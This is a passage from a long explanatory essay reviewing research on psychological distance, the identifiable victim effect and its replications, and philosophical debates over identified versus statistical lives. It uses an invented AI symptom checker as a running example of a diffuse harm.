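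Each experiment had two control groups. One read a ready-made story on the same topic. The science funding story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, and the satellite story was a NATO scenario about the everyday effects of an attack. The other group used the same writing system for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. The table shows how much higher the co-writers scored than each control group, in standard deviations with 95 per cent intervals.

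| Topic and sample | Compared with | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Ready-made story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Satellite security (894 people) | Ready-made story | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

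Co-writing made the two topics feel closer by almost the same amount, but it raised support more for satellite security than for science funding. Co-writers rated their willingness to vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security at 72 out of 100 on average, compared with 62 for people who had read the NATO scenario and 58 for those who had written about something else. For science funding, the effect on attitudes was small relative to one control group and indistinguishable from zero relative to the other.

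The method almost guaranteed some of the rise in closeness. One question was whether participants could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding might affect them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining that. The attitude results are more informative, but they also come from a questionnaire given straight after the task, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

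AI helped write the stories, but they were about research grants and satellites, not AI harms, so the experiments give no direct evidence on how to win support for AI laws.

### Whether closeness caused the change

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here closeness, and a part that does not. They calculated the part through closeness by multiplying the treatment's effect on closeness by the strength of the relation between closeness and attitudes among people in the same group. When the treatment was compared with unrelated writing, the part through closeness was 0.33 for science funding and the remainder was −0.23, giving a total effect of 0.10.

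This calculation cannot prove that closeness changed anyone's mind. Participants were randomly assigned to co-write a story, but how close they then felt to the issue was not random. A participant whose mother has waited a year to see a neurologist will probably feel closer to science funding and also support it more, whatever she writes about. Another may call the issue relevant to his life because he already favours spending more on it. In both cases, closeness and support would be correlated even if closeness had no effect on support.

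The researchers acknowledged this and calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to remove the effect. For science funding, it would have to produce a correlation of about 0.40 between closeness and attitudes, after allowing for the treatment. For satellites, the figure was about 0.6. These thresholds are about as large as the correlations the researchers observed, so the calculation shows only that the effect would disappear if something else explained the whole relation between closeness and support.

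The control groups' averages give another rough check on whether closeness alone changes support. People who read about the girl with cancer felt closer to science funding than people who wrote about celebrities or colours, by 0.44 standard deviations, but did not support it more (−0.07). The NATO scenario raised closeness by 0.51 and support by 0.12, though chance could explain the rise in support. If closeness alone had moved opinion as strongly as the correlation implies, support would have risen by about 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. These comparisons, which the researchers did not plan, suggest that feeling closer to an issue is not enough to increase support.

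Learning something new may also have mattered. The satellite story described how banks and power grids rely on satellite timing signals, and many participants commented that they had never realised how much of their day depended on satellites. Someone who learns that her card payments need satellites has a new reason to protect them, in addition to any feeling the story gave her about them.

The researchers think people are easier to move when their opinions have not yet settled, and by their count science funding gets about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. This explanation would fit the science funding results, where co-writing raised support only among people who rated their familiarity with the issue at 1 or 2 out of 7. Their support rose by 0.32 compared with the ready-made story and by 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. But the researchers did not vary how settled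 opinions were, and the two experiments used different attitude questions. Unfamiliarity also can't be the whole explanation, because the satellite story raised support by about half a standard deviation even among people who knew more about the topic.

Making a risk personal can also direct attention away from policy. In the science experiment, about an eighth of the substantive complaints came from people who said they had focused on their own predicament and stopped thinking about funding. In the satellite experiment, some participants concluded that they should keep more cash at home. Similarly, a user who comes to feel that the invented symptom checker could misjudge her own chest pain may stop using it, which protects her but not the other 40 million users.

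### Other reasons for inaction

Ben Newell, a cognitive psychologist, doubts that psychological distance explains much even when opinion does shift. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), he notes that the share of Australians "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24 to 42 per cent between 2018 and 2022, almost certainly because of the 2019–20 bushfires. He argues that calling this a fall in psychological distance adds nothing to our understanding. He would rather see campaigns persuade people that they can act and that their actions will work.

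A low sense of efficacy would explain why someone can be sure a danger is near and still do nothing. The letters trial partly fits this explanation. Support for the policies was higher among parents who thought the good future was more likely, and the letters made that future seem less likely. But support was also higher among parents who thought the bad future was more likely, so confidence in success cannot be all that matters. Both links between expectations and support are only correlations.

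Cost is a simpler explanation, and the same trial shows how much support can depend on the policy. On the seven-point scale, parents' support was 6.3 for energy efficiency, 5.8 for renewable energy subsidies, 5.0 for a heavy tax on oil and 4.2 for higher income tax. These policies differ in more than price, but support was lowest where the cost was most obvious. Still, after learning that the current average income tax rate was about 15 per cent, the parents said they would accept just under 20 per cent on average. Making a danger feel closer does not make a tax cheaper, so it may increase support most for measures that cost the public little.

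Partisanship may influence both closeness and action, so it could explain some of the link between them. But in the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, ideology explained only 3.9 per cent of the variation in the control groups' attitudes to science funding, and 0.7 per cent for satellites. Ideology also made no clear difference to how well co-writing worked. This is weak evidence against partisanship as a general explanation, because both topics divide Americans less sharply than climate change does, and party loyalty can block a law in a legislature even when it has little influence on what the public wants.

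People may also hold back because they think nobody else cares. Grist reports earlier research in which Americans thought only a minority favoured a carbon tax or a Green New Deal, when a large majority did. Van Valkengoed and colleagues suggest that constantly saying the public sees climate change as remote could make this mistake worse and discourage people from acting. On that view, campaigners would do better to tell people how many of their neighbours are already worried than to repeat that floods are coming to their town. The suggestion is plausible, but the review did not test it.

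## Identified and statistical victims

Campaigners who cannot make a danger feel nearer can still focus on an individual victim. Charities have long built appeals around a photograph of one child, and a few small experiments in the early 2000s seemed to confirm that this increases giving. Most larger studies since then have found little or no effect.

### What it means to identify a victim

The identifiable victim effect is a difference in how much help people give, but this definition doesn't specify what identifying a victim involves. Experimenters have tested quite different ways of identifying victims under the same name.

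A charity raising money for patients harmed by the invented symptom checker could vary its appeal letter in three ways. It could say that it has already chosen the patient who will get the money, instead of saying that it will choose one next week. This determines the victim but reveals nothing about her. It could add that she is Ruth Halloran and print her photograph. Or it could change the number of victims, asking for help for Halloran alone instead of for Halloran and seven other patients, all named and pictured.

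Any of these changes might raise donations while the others did nothing, and a television report about Halloran makes all of them at once.

### The founding experiments

Small and Loewenstein tested the effect of determination alone, meaning whether the victim has already been chosen. In their $10 game, 46 per cent of the students gave away at least half of their money if they had already drawn the loser's number, compared with 19 per cent of those who were about to draw it. Outside the laboratory, the researchers paid 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places $5 to fill in a survey, and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for poor families. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen which one would get a house or that it had yet to choose. Nobody learned which family it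 was. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

The best-known experiments gave the victim a name and a face. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills each for a survey about technology, then gave them a letter from Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson used the example of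 "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas, and said the public sent more than $700,000 for her.

| Average gift out of $5 | Without the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Letter with figures | $1.17 | $1.26 |

Teaching people about the effect removed it, but only by reducing what they gave to Rokia. The researchers had predicted this, arguing that people feel sympathy quickly, before they think carefully, and that careful thought can suppress sympathy but cannot create it.

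People might have taken "more strongly" as a hint that gifts to identified victims were too large, so in a second experiment the lesson for some people was that statistics arouse *less* reaction. The gifts were much the same. A third experiment, with 159 people, replaced the lesson with the figures. People gave $2.38 when shown Rokia alone, $1.14 when shown the figures alone and $1.43 when shown both. Learning about millions of other hungry people had apparently made them less willing to help Rokia. In the last experiment, people who had just done sums gave less to Rokia than people who had described their feelings, but the choice of task made no difference to gifts for the statistical victims.

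The two letters differed in more than identification. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's letter had a picture and explained what the money would do, and that it told a story about a child, while the other listed facts in bullet points and covered adults as well. The letters also differed in the proportion of victims helped, which was the only one of four possible causes of the identifiable victim effect with strong support in Jenni and Loewenstein's earlier surveys.

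The experiment also did not show that sympathy was responsible. People who read about Rokia did not report clearly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. Feelings and gifts were more closely correlated among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

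In *The identified victim effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) also varied the number of victims. In one experiment, just over a hundred students at the Hebrew University said how much they would contribute to expensive treatment for one sick child or for eight, with or without names, ages and photographs. Identifying the single child greatly increased contributions, but identifying all eight made essentially no difference. Students also reported the most distress over the single identified child. If this finding is right, a campaigner with eight victims would do better to show only one of them.

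### Pooling the evidence and trying again

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow circumstances, such as appeals for money with a photograph of a poor child.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed these results with a correction for publication bias. The average correlation fell to 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004, and the data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The interval looks more precise than it should because the method averages over several statistical models and gives most of the weight to those with no effect, which pulls the interval towards zero. The largest studies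 are easier to interpret because publication bias distorts them less. The three with the most statistical power all found almost no effect, and one, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

Maier's team also repeated the Rokia experiment, using hypothetical donations. Identification accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in gifts in the original experiment but none in the replication, where the upper end of the interval was 0.3 per cent. Because the replication found no effect, it could not show whether a lesson removes it.

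Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, did the same for Kogut and Ritov's experiment. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules they had set in advance. Participants read about one child or eight children who would die without a drug costing $500,000, and imagined giving away some of the $5 they had just earned. The average offer was about $3 whether they read about one child or eight, and naming and picturing the children did not raise it. Distress and sympathy didn't rise either.

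The researchers also gave some of the children Russian names and described them as Russian. These children were offered 0.24 standard deviations less than children described as American, and 0.19 less than children with no name. Identifying a victim can evidently reduce help if it tells people that the victim is a foreigner.

Hart and colleagues tried to remove the differences they had criticised in the Rokia letters. Their 1,085 American participants read the same story of hunger, told about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Participants had a chance to win $50 and said how much of it they would donate. The two versions produced no clear difference in feelings, donations or willingness to volunteer, and the pictures made no difference either. An earlier experiment with 924 people, about one, five or millions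 of single mothers in poverty, had also found no clear difference.

### Concern or guilt

Even if people did give more to an identified child, they might do so because they cared more about her or because they felt worse about refusing. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) designed a registered report, *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, to test these explanations using real donations to children in need.

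Participants chose between taking 60 pence and leaving a child 10 pence, or taking 50 pence and giving the child 50. Some saw all of these amounts. Others saw only their own payment and knew that there was an even chance that the 60-pence option was better for the child as well. They could click a button to find out for free. People who care about the child have good reason to click, but people who give only to avoid feeling guilty have a reason not to, because if they don't know, they have an excuse for taking the extra 10 pence. So if seeing a face increases giving by making people feel guilty, it should also make more people avoid the button.

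More than half of participants avoided the information by never clicking to reveal it. When the options actually conflicted, the share who chose generously fell from over 90 per cent among people who were shown all the amounts to about 60 per cent among those who had to click to see them. But identification made no clear difference to how many people clicked, or to generosity when people saw all the amounts, so there was no extra generosity for concern or guilt to explain. In the first study, with 1,765 participants, 93 per cent were generous to a child whom the researchers had already selected and 92 per cent to one they had yet to select. In the second, with 1,737, the figures were 91 per cent for a child with a name, age and photograph and 93 per cent for a child without them.

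Vu and colleagues suspect that so many people were generous anyway that identification had no room to add anything. This is plausible for the comparison between 93 and 92 per cent, but not for the people who saw only their own payment, because about 40 per cent of them chose selfishly when the options conflicted. In this group, 64 per cent were generous to the named child and 66 per cent to the unnamed one. More were generous to a child who was merely selected in advance (65 per cent) than to one not yet selected (56 or 59 per cent; the paper gives both figures). This is a hint that determination alone may increase generosity, though the name and photograph did not increase it further.

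### Stronger feelings without larger gifts

Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, had reason to want the identifiable victim effect to appear, because they planned to study how it combined with another fundraising technique, and they kept strengthening their materials. Their appeal asked for Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. Adding a girl's photograph did not raise hypothetical donations, and neither did adding a photograph with a story about four-year-old Laura, who enjoys kindergarten because it has toys she doesn't have at home.

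Next they asked 1,500 people to consider the appeal, and told those who saw the girl's photograph to form a vivid mental image of a child who gets no present on Christmas Day. These people reported about half a standard deviation more distress than those who read only the plain appeal, but they offered no more money. The imagining alone, without the photograph, could have caused the extra distress. Still, the result is nearly the reverse of the original Rokia experiment, in which gifts differed clearly and reported feelings did not.

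The experiment on AI mentioned earlier, in which stories with individual victims aroused more concern than statistical ones, measured concern rather than action. In the kindergarten experiments, people could feel more upset about a child without doing more for her, so readers who are more worried by a story about AI will not necessarily do more in response.

### Real money, online samples and changed materials

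Many of these failures involved hypothetical donations, and defenders of the effect can object that people who would imagine giving to anybody might be more selective with real money. But the Kogut and Ritov experiment that Majumder's team repeated also used hypothetical contributions, and it found the effect. Vu and colleagues used real donations and did not find it. Hart and colleagues also cite a test by Lesner and Rasmussen in which fundraising letters about an identifiable victim did no better than letters with statistics.

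The retests described here also recruited participants online, whereas Small and colleagues approached people in person and an experimenter waited to collect the envelope. People alone at a computer may read less carefully, but Majumder's participants read carefully enough to treat Russian and American children differently, and Vu's responded strongly to the chance to remain ignorant.

Changes to the materials are harder to dismiss. Majumder and colleagues blurred the photographs slightly and capped offers at $5, while Kogut and Ritov had let people name any amount. More than a third of participants in one condition offered the full $5, so the cap may have hidden some differences. Moche and colleagues reused an appeal that had produced the effect before, but found the opposite. People offered $55.51 after a letter from the parents of a girl with cancer and $70.70 after a plain description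 of a hospital's work. But the girl had died, and the money would go to 20 other children, so readers may have been sad about her without seeing how a gift would help.

Hart's team deliberately gave both letters the same format and the same explanation of how money would help. If the effect disappears once the letters match, the format may have caused it.

Replications of the founding studies are still scarce. A catalogue kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of *Sympathy and callousness* and one of Kogut and Ritov's paper. Both failed, and neither used real money. Repeating the Rokia experiment on a campus, with a large sample and real cash, would answer several of these objections.

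Mood may also matter. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people donated more to identified victims after being put in a bad mood, but not after being put in a good one. If that holds up, studies could disagree because their participants were in different moods, and the effect would not be a reliable general rule.

The strongest evidence in favour comes from fundraising experiments in which people gave real money without knowing they were in a study. *Do Sympathy Biases Induce Charitable Giving?* (2016) describes an experiment that mailed letters with randomly varied content to about 185,000 potential new donors in India. Appeals built around an identifiable victim brought in more donors and more money. A second experiment, with past donors, found a smaller effect in percentage terms.

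The Indian result and the near-zero averages may both be right. Suppose a charity posts 100,000 plain letters and 100,000 letters about a named victim, and that 200 people respond to the plain letter and 300 to the other. These figures are invented but plausible, since very few people answer such letters. The letter about a named victim would have brought in 50 per cent more donors, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Yet the response rate would have risen only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, which an experiment with 2,000 people would almost certainly fail to detect. An effect of this size should matter to a fundraiser, but it doesn't show that people in general respond to identified victims and not to statistics.

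On this evidence, the average effect of identifying a victim on small gifts is probably no more than 0.1 standard deviations, and it may be zero. The early estimates of 0.6 or more are not credible as a general effect. Some appeals may do much better than average, but nobody has reliably shown which ones. The evidence on determination alone is limited, since two small experiments found an effect and one large study found no clear effect.

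### A letter and a news story

Small and colleagues introduce the subject with cases on a much larger scale than the experiments. Besides Baby Jessica, they mention the £275,000 quickly raised for the medical care of Ali Abbas, a boy wounded in Iraq, and the more than $48,000 given to rescue a dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific. Experiments with $5 cannot refute these cases, because reading a letter once is very different from following a news story for weeks. With such a story, millions of people see the same victim at the same time and know that others are watching. Journalists report new developments, and there is often a deadline or somebody to blame.

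But these cases cannot prove the effect either. People remember Baby Jessica because the response was extraordinary. Local newspapers often print names and photographs of injured children, and most of those children do not receive donations on that scale. Measuring the effect of a face would require comparing similar stories with and without one, including stories that drew little response.

An identified victim can also serve as a symbol of a larger group rather than as the recipient of help. The photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who drowned in 2015, made him such a symbol. According to the trade publication Research Live, Paul Slovic used Google data to show that searches for the boy's name were accompanied by even more searches for "Syria" and "refugees", and large donations followed within days. The money could not help Kurdi and was for other refugees, most of them unknown to the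 donors. The teenagers named in AI legislation have a similar role, which the Rokia experiments did not test.

### From gifts to policies

A law against a diffuse harm needs political support more than donations, and there is some evidence that stories about individuals reduce that support. Hart and colleagues report that the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. In an earlier experiment by Hart, people who read about the danger of climate change to many polar bears were more supportive of climate policies than people who read about one bear.

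One possible reason is that a story about an individual can lead the audience to hold that individual responsible. Viewers who hear that Ruth Halloran took an antacid for chest pain may ask why she trusted a computer program instead of calling an ambulance. Viewers who hear a figure of 200 deaths a year have no individual's decisions to question, and may suspect a fault in the product.

Hart and colleagues tested for this reversal in both of their 2018 experiments and did not find it. Support for government aid was about the same after individual and general appeals. In the experiment on single mothers, participants supported the proposed bills more when the mothers lived in the United States than when they lived in Kenya, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations on the published figures, although the amount they would donate did not clearly differ. The bills would have spent federal money, so participants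 may have thought that a government owes more to its own residents, whether or not they felt more sympathy for the American mothers.

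## Whether it is wrong to favour identified people

Psychologists often call the preference for identified victims a bias, which implies that it is a mistake. Experiments on giving can measure the preference, but whether it is a mistake depends on what people owe one another. Philosophers disagree about that, and several of them debate it in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015). The editors point out that the preference leads societies to prioritise spending on treatment over prevention.

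### One trapped miner or two unknown ones

The philosopher Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a miner called Jones who will die underground unless the company pays for a costly rescue. The same money would make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. On average, the safety equipment would save

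100 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 2 lives.

The argument for buying the equipment has four premises:

1. Every life has equal worth.
2. A miner who dies in a later accident will be as real as Jones and will lose as much.
3. It makes no moral difference whether anyone knows beforehand who will die.
4. When lives are at stake on both sides, it is better to save more of them.

In 2009, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that because all lives have equal worth, there is no sound moral reason to put identified AIDS patients first if prevention would save more people. Frick explains their argument in his chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*.

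The dispute is mainly about premises 3 and 4. Premise 1 matters less to the argument than it seems to, because one can believe that Jones's life is worth no more than anyone else's and still deny that a hundred small reductions in risk together outweigh his death.

### Complaints before and after the fact

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, gives a reason to deny that favouring identified people is wrong. On this theory, an action is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so their objections can't be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann however many people had headaches, because none of them would have a complaint as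 strong as hers.

Risk complicates this, because it is unclear whether a complaint should reflect what might happen to a person or what does happen. Frick shows the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- The crippling vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of no protection, which means death.
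- The selective vaccine protects 999,000 children fully and fails for 1,000 whom doctors can already name.

After-the-fact (*ex post*) contractualists look at how people will end up. With the risky vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. They would therefore choose the crippling vaccine, and they see little difference between the other two.

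Before-the-fact (*ex ante*) contractualists, including Frick, discount each child's complaint by the chance that the harm will happen to that child. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The crippling vaccine then gives each child 8, while the risky one gives 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. A doctor who cared only about Ann's child would choose the risky vaccine, and so would a doctor who cared only about any other child. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Caspar Hare (2016) argues that if it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, it is fine to do so for a whole group at once.

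The selective vaccine is different because officials could not tell the 1,000 named children that it was a good bet for them. Jones is in a similar position. He faces certain death, whereas each of the other miners can complain only of an extra 2 percentage points of risk. Frick's theory does not add complaints together, so it favours rescuing Jones. The argument does not depend on sympathy for Jones or on seeing his face. As Rüger points out, it favours an identified person only when that person has the strongest claim, so it does not show that identification matters in itself.

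### How far the priority goes

If the selective vaccine failed for only one known child instead of 1,000, before-the-fact reasoning would still favour the risky vaccine, even though about 1,000 children would die to spare one. The known child, facing certain death, would still have the strongest complaint.

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) contains a similar objection to the theory. Officials can save either a Californian called Ted or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000, so strict before-the-fact contractualists would save Ted. Francis considers that conclusion plainly false, and it is hard to disagree.

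Frick accepts that his theory can go too far. If 1,000 other people worked in the mine, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 other deaths on average, and Frick would let him die. He says that concern for people's overall well-being must sometimes override individual complaints. Francis replies that if Frick can work out when well-being should count, so that 800 lives outweigh one but headaches never do, it is unclear why his theory still needs individual complaints. John (2014) is less critical in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finding that before-the-fact contractualism matches common intuitions in many conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, but possibly not in all of them.

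Rüger objects that before-the-fact reasoning makes whether a vaccine is permissible depend on what people know. Suppose doctors test all the children, find 1,000 for whom the selective vaccine will fail, and then lose the names in a computer breakdown. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1 per cent risk, so before-the-fact reasoning permits the vaccine, although it ruled it out when the names were known. Recovering the files would rule it out again, though the same children would die either way. The unopened log of 200 account numbers in the symptom-checker example raises the same difficulty.

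Frick considers a version in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks officials may then give the vaccine without testing. That is sensible advice about how much to spend on identifying them, but it implies that an acceptable vaccine could become unacceptable if the test became cheaper.

Rüger also argues that the theory allows the kind of adding up that contractualists set out to avoid. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving their occupants with scars that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he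 shoots at the others. Before-the-fact contractualists must then let one person die to spare 25 others from scars.

### Victims who will be just as real

Many people's first reaction to the vaccines is that the children who die will be real children, whether or not anyone could have named them. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, turns this thought into the rule that complaints should be discounted by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, rather than by each individual's chance of suffering it. On this view, not knowing who will die does not weaken the case for preventing the greater harm.

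The rule does not automatically favour the mine's safety equipment. Rüger calculates that the equipment has only about a 60 per cent chance of saving two or more miners, and a 13 per cent chance of saving nobody. An after-the-fact contractualist can take these odds into account and might still rescue Jones.

The view has more trouble with ordinary life, where small risks to many people are unavoidable. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that forbid adding up would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct that carries some risk for others. Francis mentions a vaccine that protects against a serious but non-fatal disease and carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. If 100 million children receive it, about 100 will die, so after-the-fact contractualists seem bound to forbid it even though it is a good bet for every child. Scanlon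 originally held the after-the-fact view but has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

Francis also objects that after-the-fact contractualism can require officials to prevent a death even when no individual has a strong enough complaint to justify that requirement. Suppose that Bill has one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and will die if his number comes up. Officials can either cancel the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. Surely they may prevent the broken fingers, just as one may drive a person with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. Now suppose that 99 million people, including Bill, have one ticket each. There is a 99 per cent chance that somebody will die, so after-the-fact contractualists would say that officials must cancel the lottery. Yet Bill's risk is the same as before, and nobody else's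 is greater.

Francis proposes counting small risks of death, but not headaches, against certain death, and adding those risks up according to their probability. This supports saving the 800 New Yorkers without implying that enough headaches could outweigh a life. It also gives up Frick's reason for rescuing Jones, because the other miners' risks now add up to two expected deaths.

### Concentrated risk and the duty to rescue

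Norman Daniels at first thought that the preference for identified victims had no moral force. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), he writes that arguments on both sides convinced him that reasonable people can disagree. He argues, for example, that it matters how concentrated a risk is. Suppose that Alice will die without help, and so will one of four other people, though nobody knows which. A doctor can save either Alice or the unknown person. Either choice saves one life, but without help each of the four has a 75 per cent chance of surviving, while Alice has none. Daniels sees this as a reason to help Alice.

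Hare has objected that people who die are not much better off for having had a good chance of living. Fairness about chances can also favour unidentified people. If five men are all about to die, and a rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four at random, the second option gives a chance to four men instead of one. Even if concentrated risk is a reason to save Jones, Daniels's argument does not establish how many other lives that reason could outweigh.

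Others would say that Jones is in danger now and that decent people do not leave a man to die underground. Ethicists call this the rule of rescue. But the duty applies to anyone in an emergency, identified or not. If rescuers heard tapping through the rock and had no idea who was there, they would have the same duty to dig. And the 100 other miners are not in an emergency, even if the company has all their names on its payroll.

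Marcel Verweij's chapter in the 2015 collection considers whether group solidarity could justify the rule. Miners might well work with more confidence if they knew others would try to rescue them. But that confidence benefits everyone in the mine, so people who add up benefits can count it too.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will benefit

Hare has also examined choices in which the rescuer does not know who is where. In one case from *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), rowing left will save one person in three hours and rowing right will save another in two and a half. If each person is equally likely to be in either place, rowing right gives both of them better prospects, so Hare would row right.

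Similar reasoning counts against rescuing Jones. Suppose the company sets its policy before the accident, when any of the 101 miners could turn out to be the one underground. Rescuing the trapped miner would lead to three deaths on average, a risk of 2.97 per cent for each miner. Buying the equipment would lead to two deaths, the trapped miner and one later victim, a risk of 1.98 per cent. Every miner therefore has reason to prefer the equipment. Frick could reply that after the accident this policy is no longer good for Jones, and that the company must justify itself to him as he is now. But this reply is less convincing if the company announced the policy years earlier and Jones would have voted for it.

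In "Obligations to Merely Statistical People" (2012), Hare gives identification some weight. Rescuing an identified person does something very good for one individual, while prevention that works by chance only improves many people's odds, and there may be no fact about which person it saved. But he thinks the duty to help two statistical people is stronger than the duty to help one identified person, so identification matters little except when the numbers are equal.

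### What a regulator should do about the symptom checker

Suppose a regulator can pay either for a treatment that Ruth Halloran will die without or for removing the fault that kills 200 users a year. People who add up lives would remove the fault. After-the-fact contractualists would agree, because each of the 200 will have a complaint as strong as Halloran's, and Scanlon allows the larger number to decide between equally strong complaints. Strict before-the-fact contractualists would treat Halloran, because she faces certain death while each user faces a risk of 1 in 200,000. Frick himself would presumably remove the fault for the sake of overall well-being. Daniels's argument and the rule of rescue both favour Halloran, but they would have to count for a great deal to outweigh 200 deaths.

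The two kinds of contractualist reverse their positions if the fault cannot be removed and the regulator must decide whether to ban the tool. Francis cites roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States, so a year's use of the symptom checker is about as dangerous as 50 trips. Many users might accept that risk for quick medical advice. If the tool is a good bet for each of them, before-the-fact contractualists would allow it, but strict after-the-fact contractualists would ban it because no user's saved time compares with a death. An official who adds up costs and benefits would need to put a price on the deaths. At the $5.8 million per life that the Environmental Protection Agency once used, the deaths come to $29 per user per year, so the official should allow the tool if its other benefits are worth more than that.

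The before-the-fact case for allowing the tool also depends on who bears the risk. If all 200 deaths occurred among 20,000 users with a particular heart condition, each of those users would face a 1 in 100 risk of death, which might far outweigh the tool's benefits to them. By Frick's reasoning about the expensive test, the regulator's ignorance of this would be an excuse only if finding out were too expensive.

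The theorists divide differently over a flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 200,000 users at once. Otsuka and Francis would treat it as seriously as the fault that kills 200 people every year, because the expected harm is the same. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that contractualists should give priority to complaints that they know will belong to an actual person. That suggests fixing the yearly fault first, because it will almost certainly kill somebody, whereas the other flaw will probably kill nobody.

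Whatever the regulator decides about the tool, Halloran may ask the company for compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) argues that before-the-fact contractualists cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities are owed compensation. If the symptom checker's expected benefit to Halloran outweighed its risk when she typed in her chest pain, the company can say the risk was already justified to her, and the regulator would need some other reason to make it pay.

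## Why concern does not grow with the number of victims

Most people's reactions do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, whether or not anyone can identify them. An official who adds up lives will treat a fault that kills 200 people a year as a hundred times as bad as one that kills two, but most people do not react that way.

Suppose news of two deaths from the symptom checker causes a reader 10 units of distress. If news of 200 deaths would cause 12 units, the reader shows scope insensitivity, because concern grows far less than the number of victims. One possible reason is psychic numbing, in which the feeling for each victim weakens, here from 5 units to 0.06. But people can be insensitive to scope without being numb, for instance if they give $20 to any good cause regardless of its size. If 200 deaths would cause only 6 units of distress, total concern has fallen, which psychologists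 call compassion fade or compassion collapse. Claiming that this happens is much stronger than claiming that people become numb, since it implies that campaigners would do better not to mention most of the deaths.

### Birds in oil ponds

The classic demonstration of scope insensitivity came from a legal dispute. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to base part of their claim on surveys asking what people would pay to protect nature, including places they would never visit. It hired economists to test such surveys. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people at two shopping malls about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Each person read that about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way each year, then stated the most their household would pay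 annually, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets.

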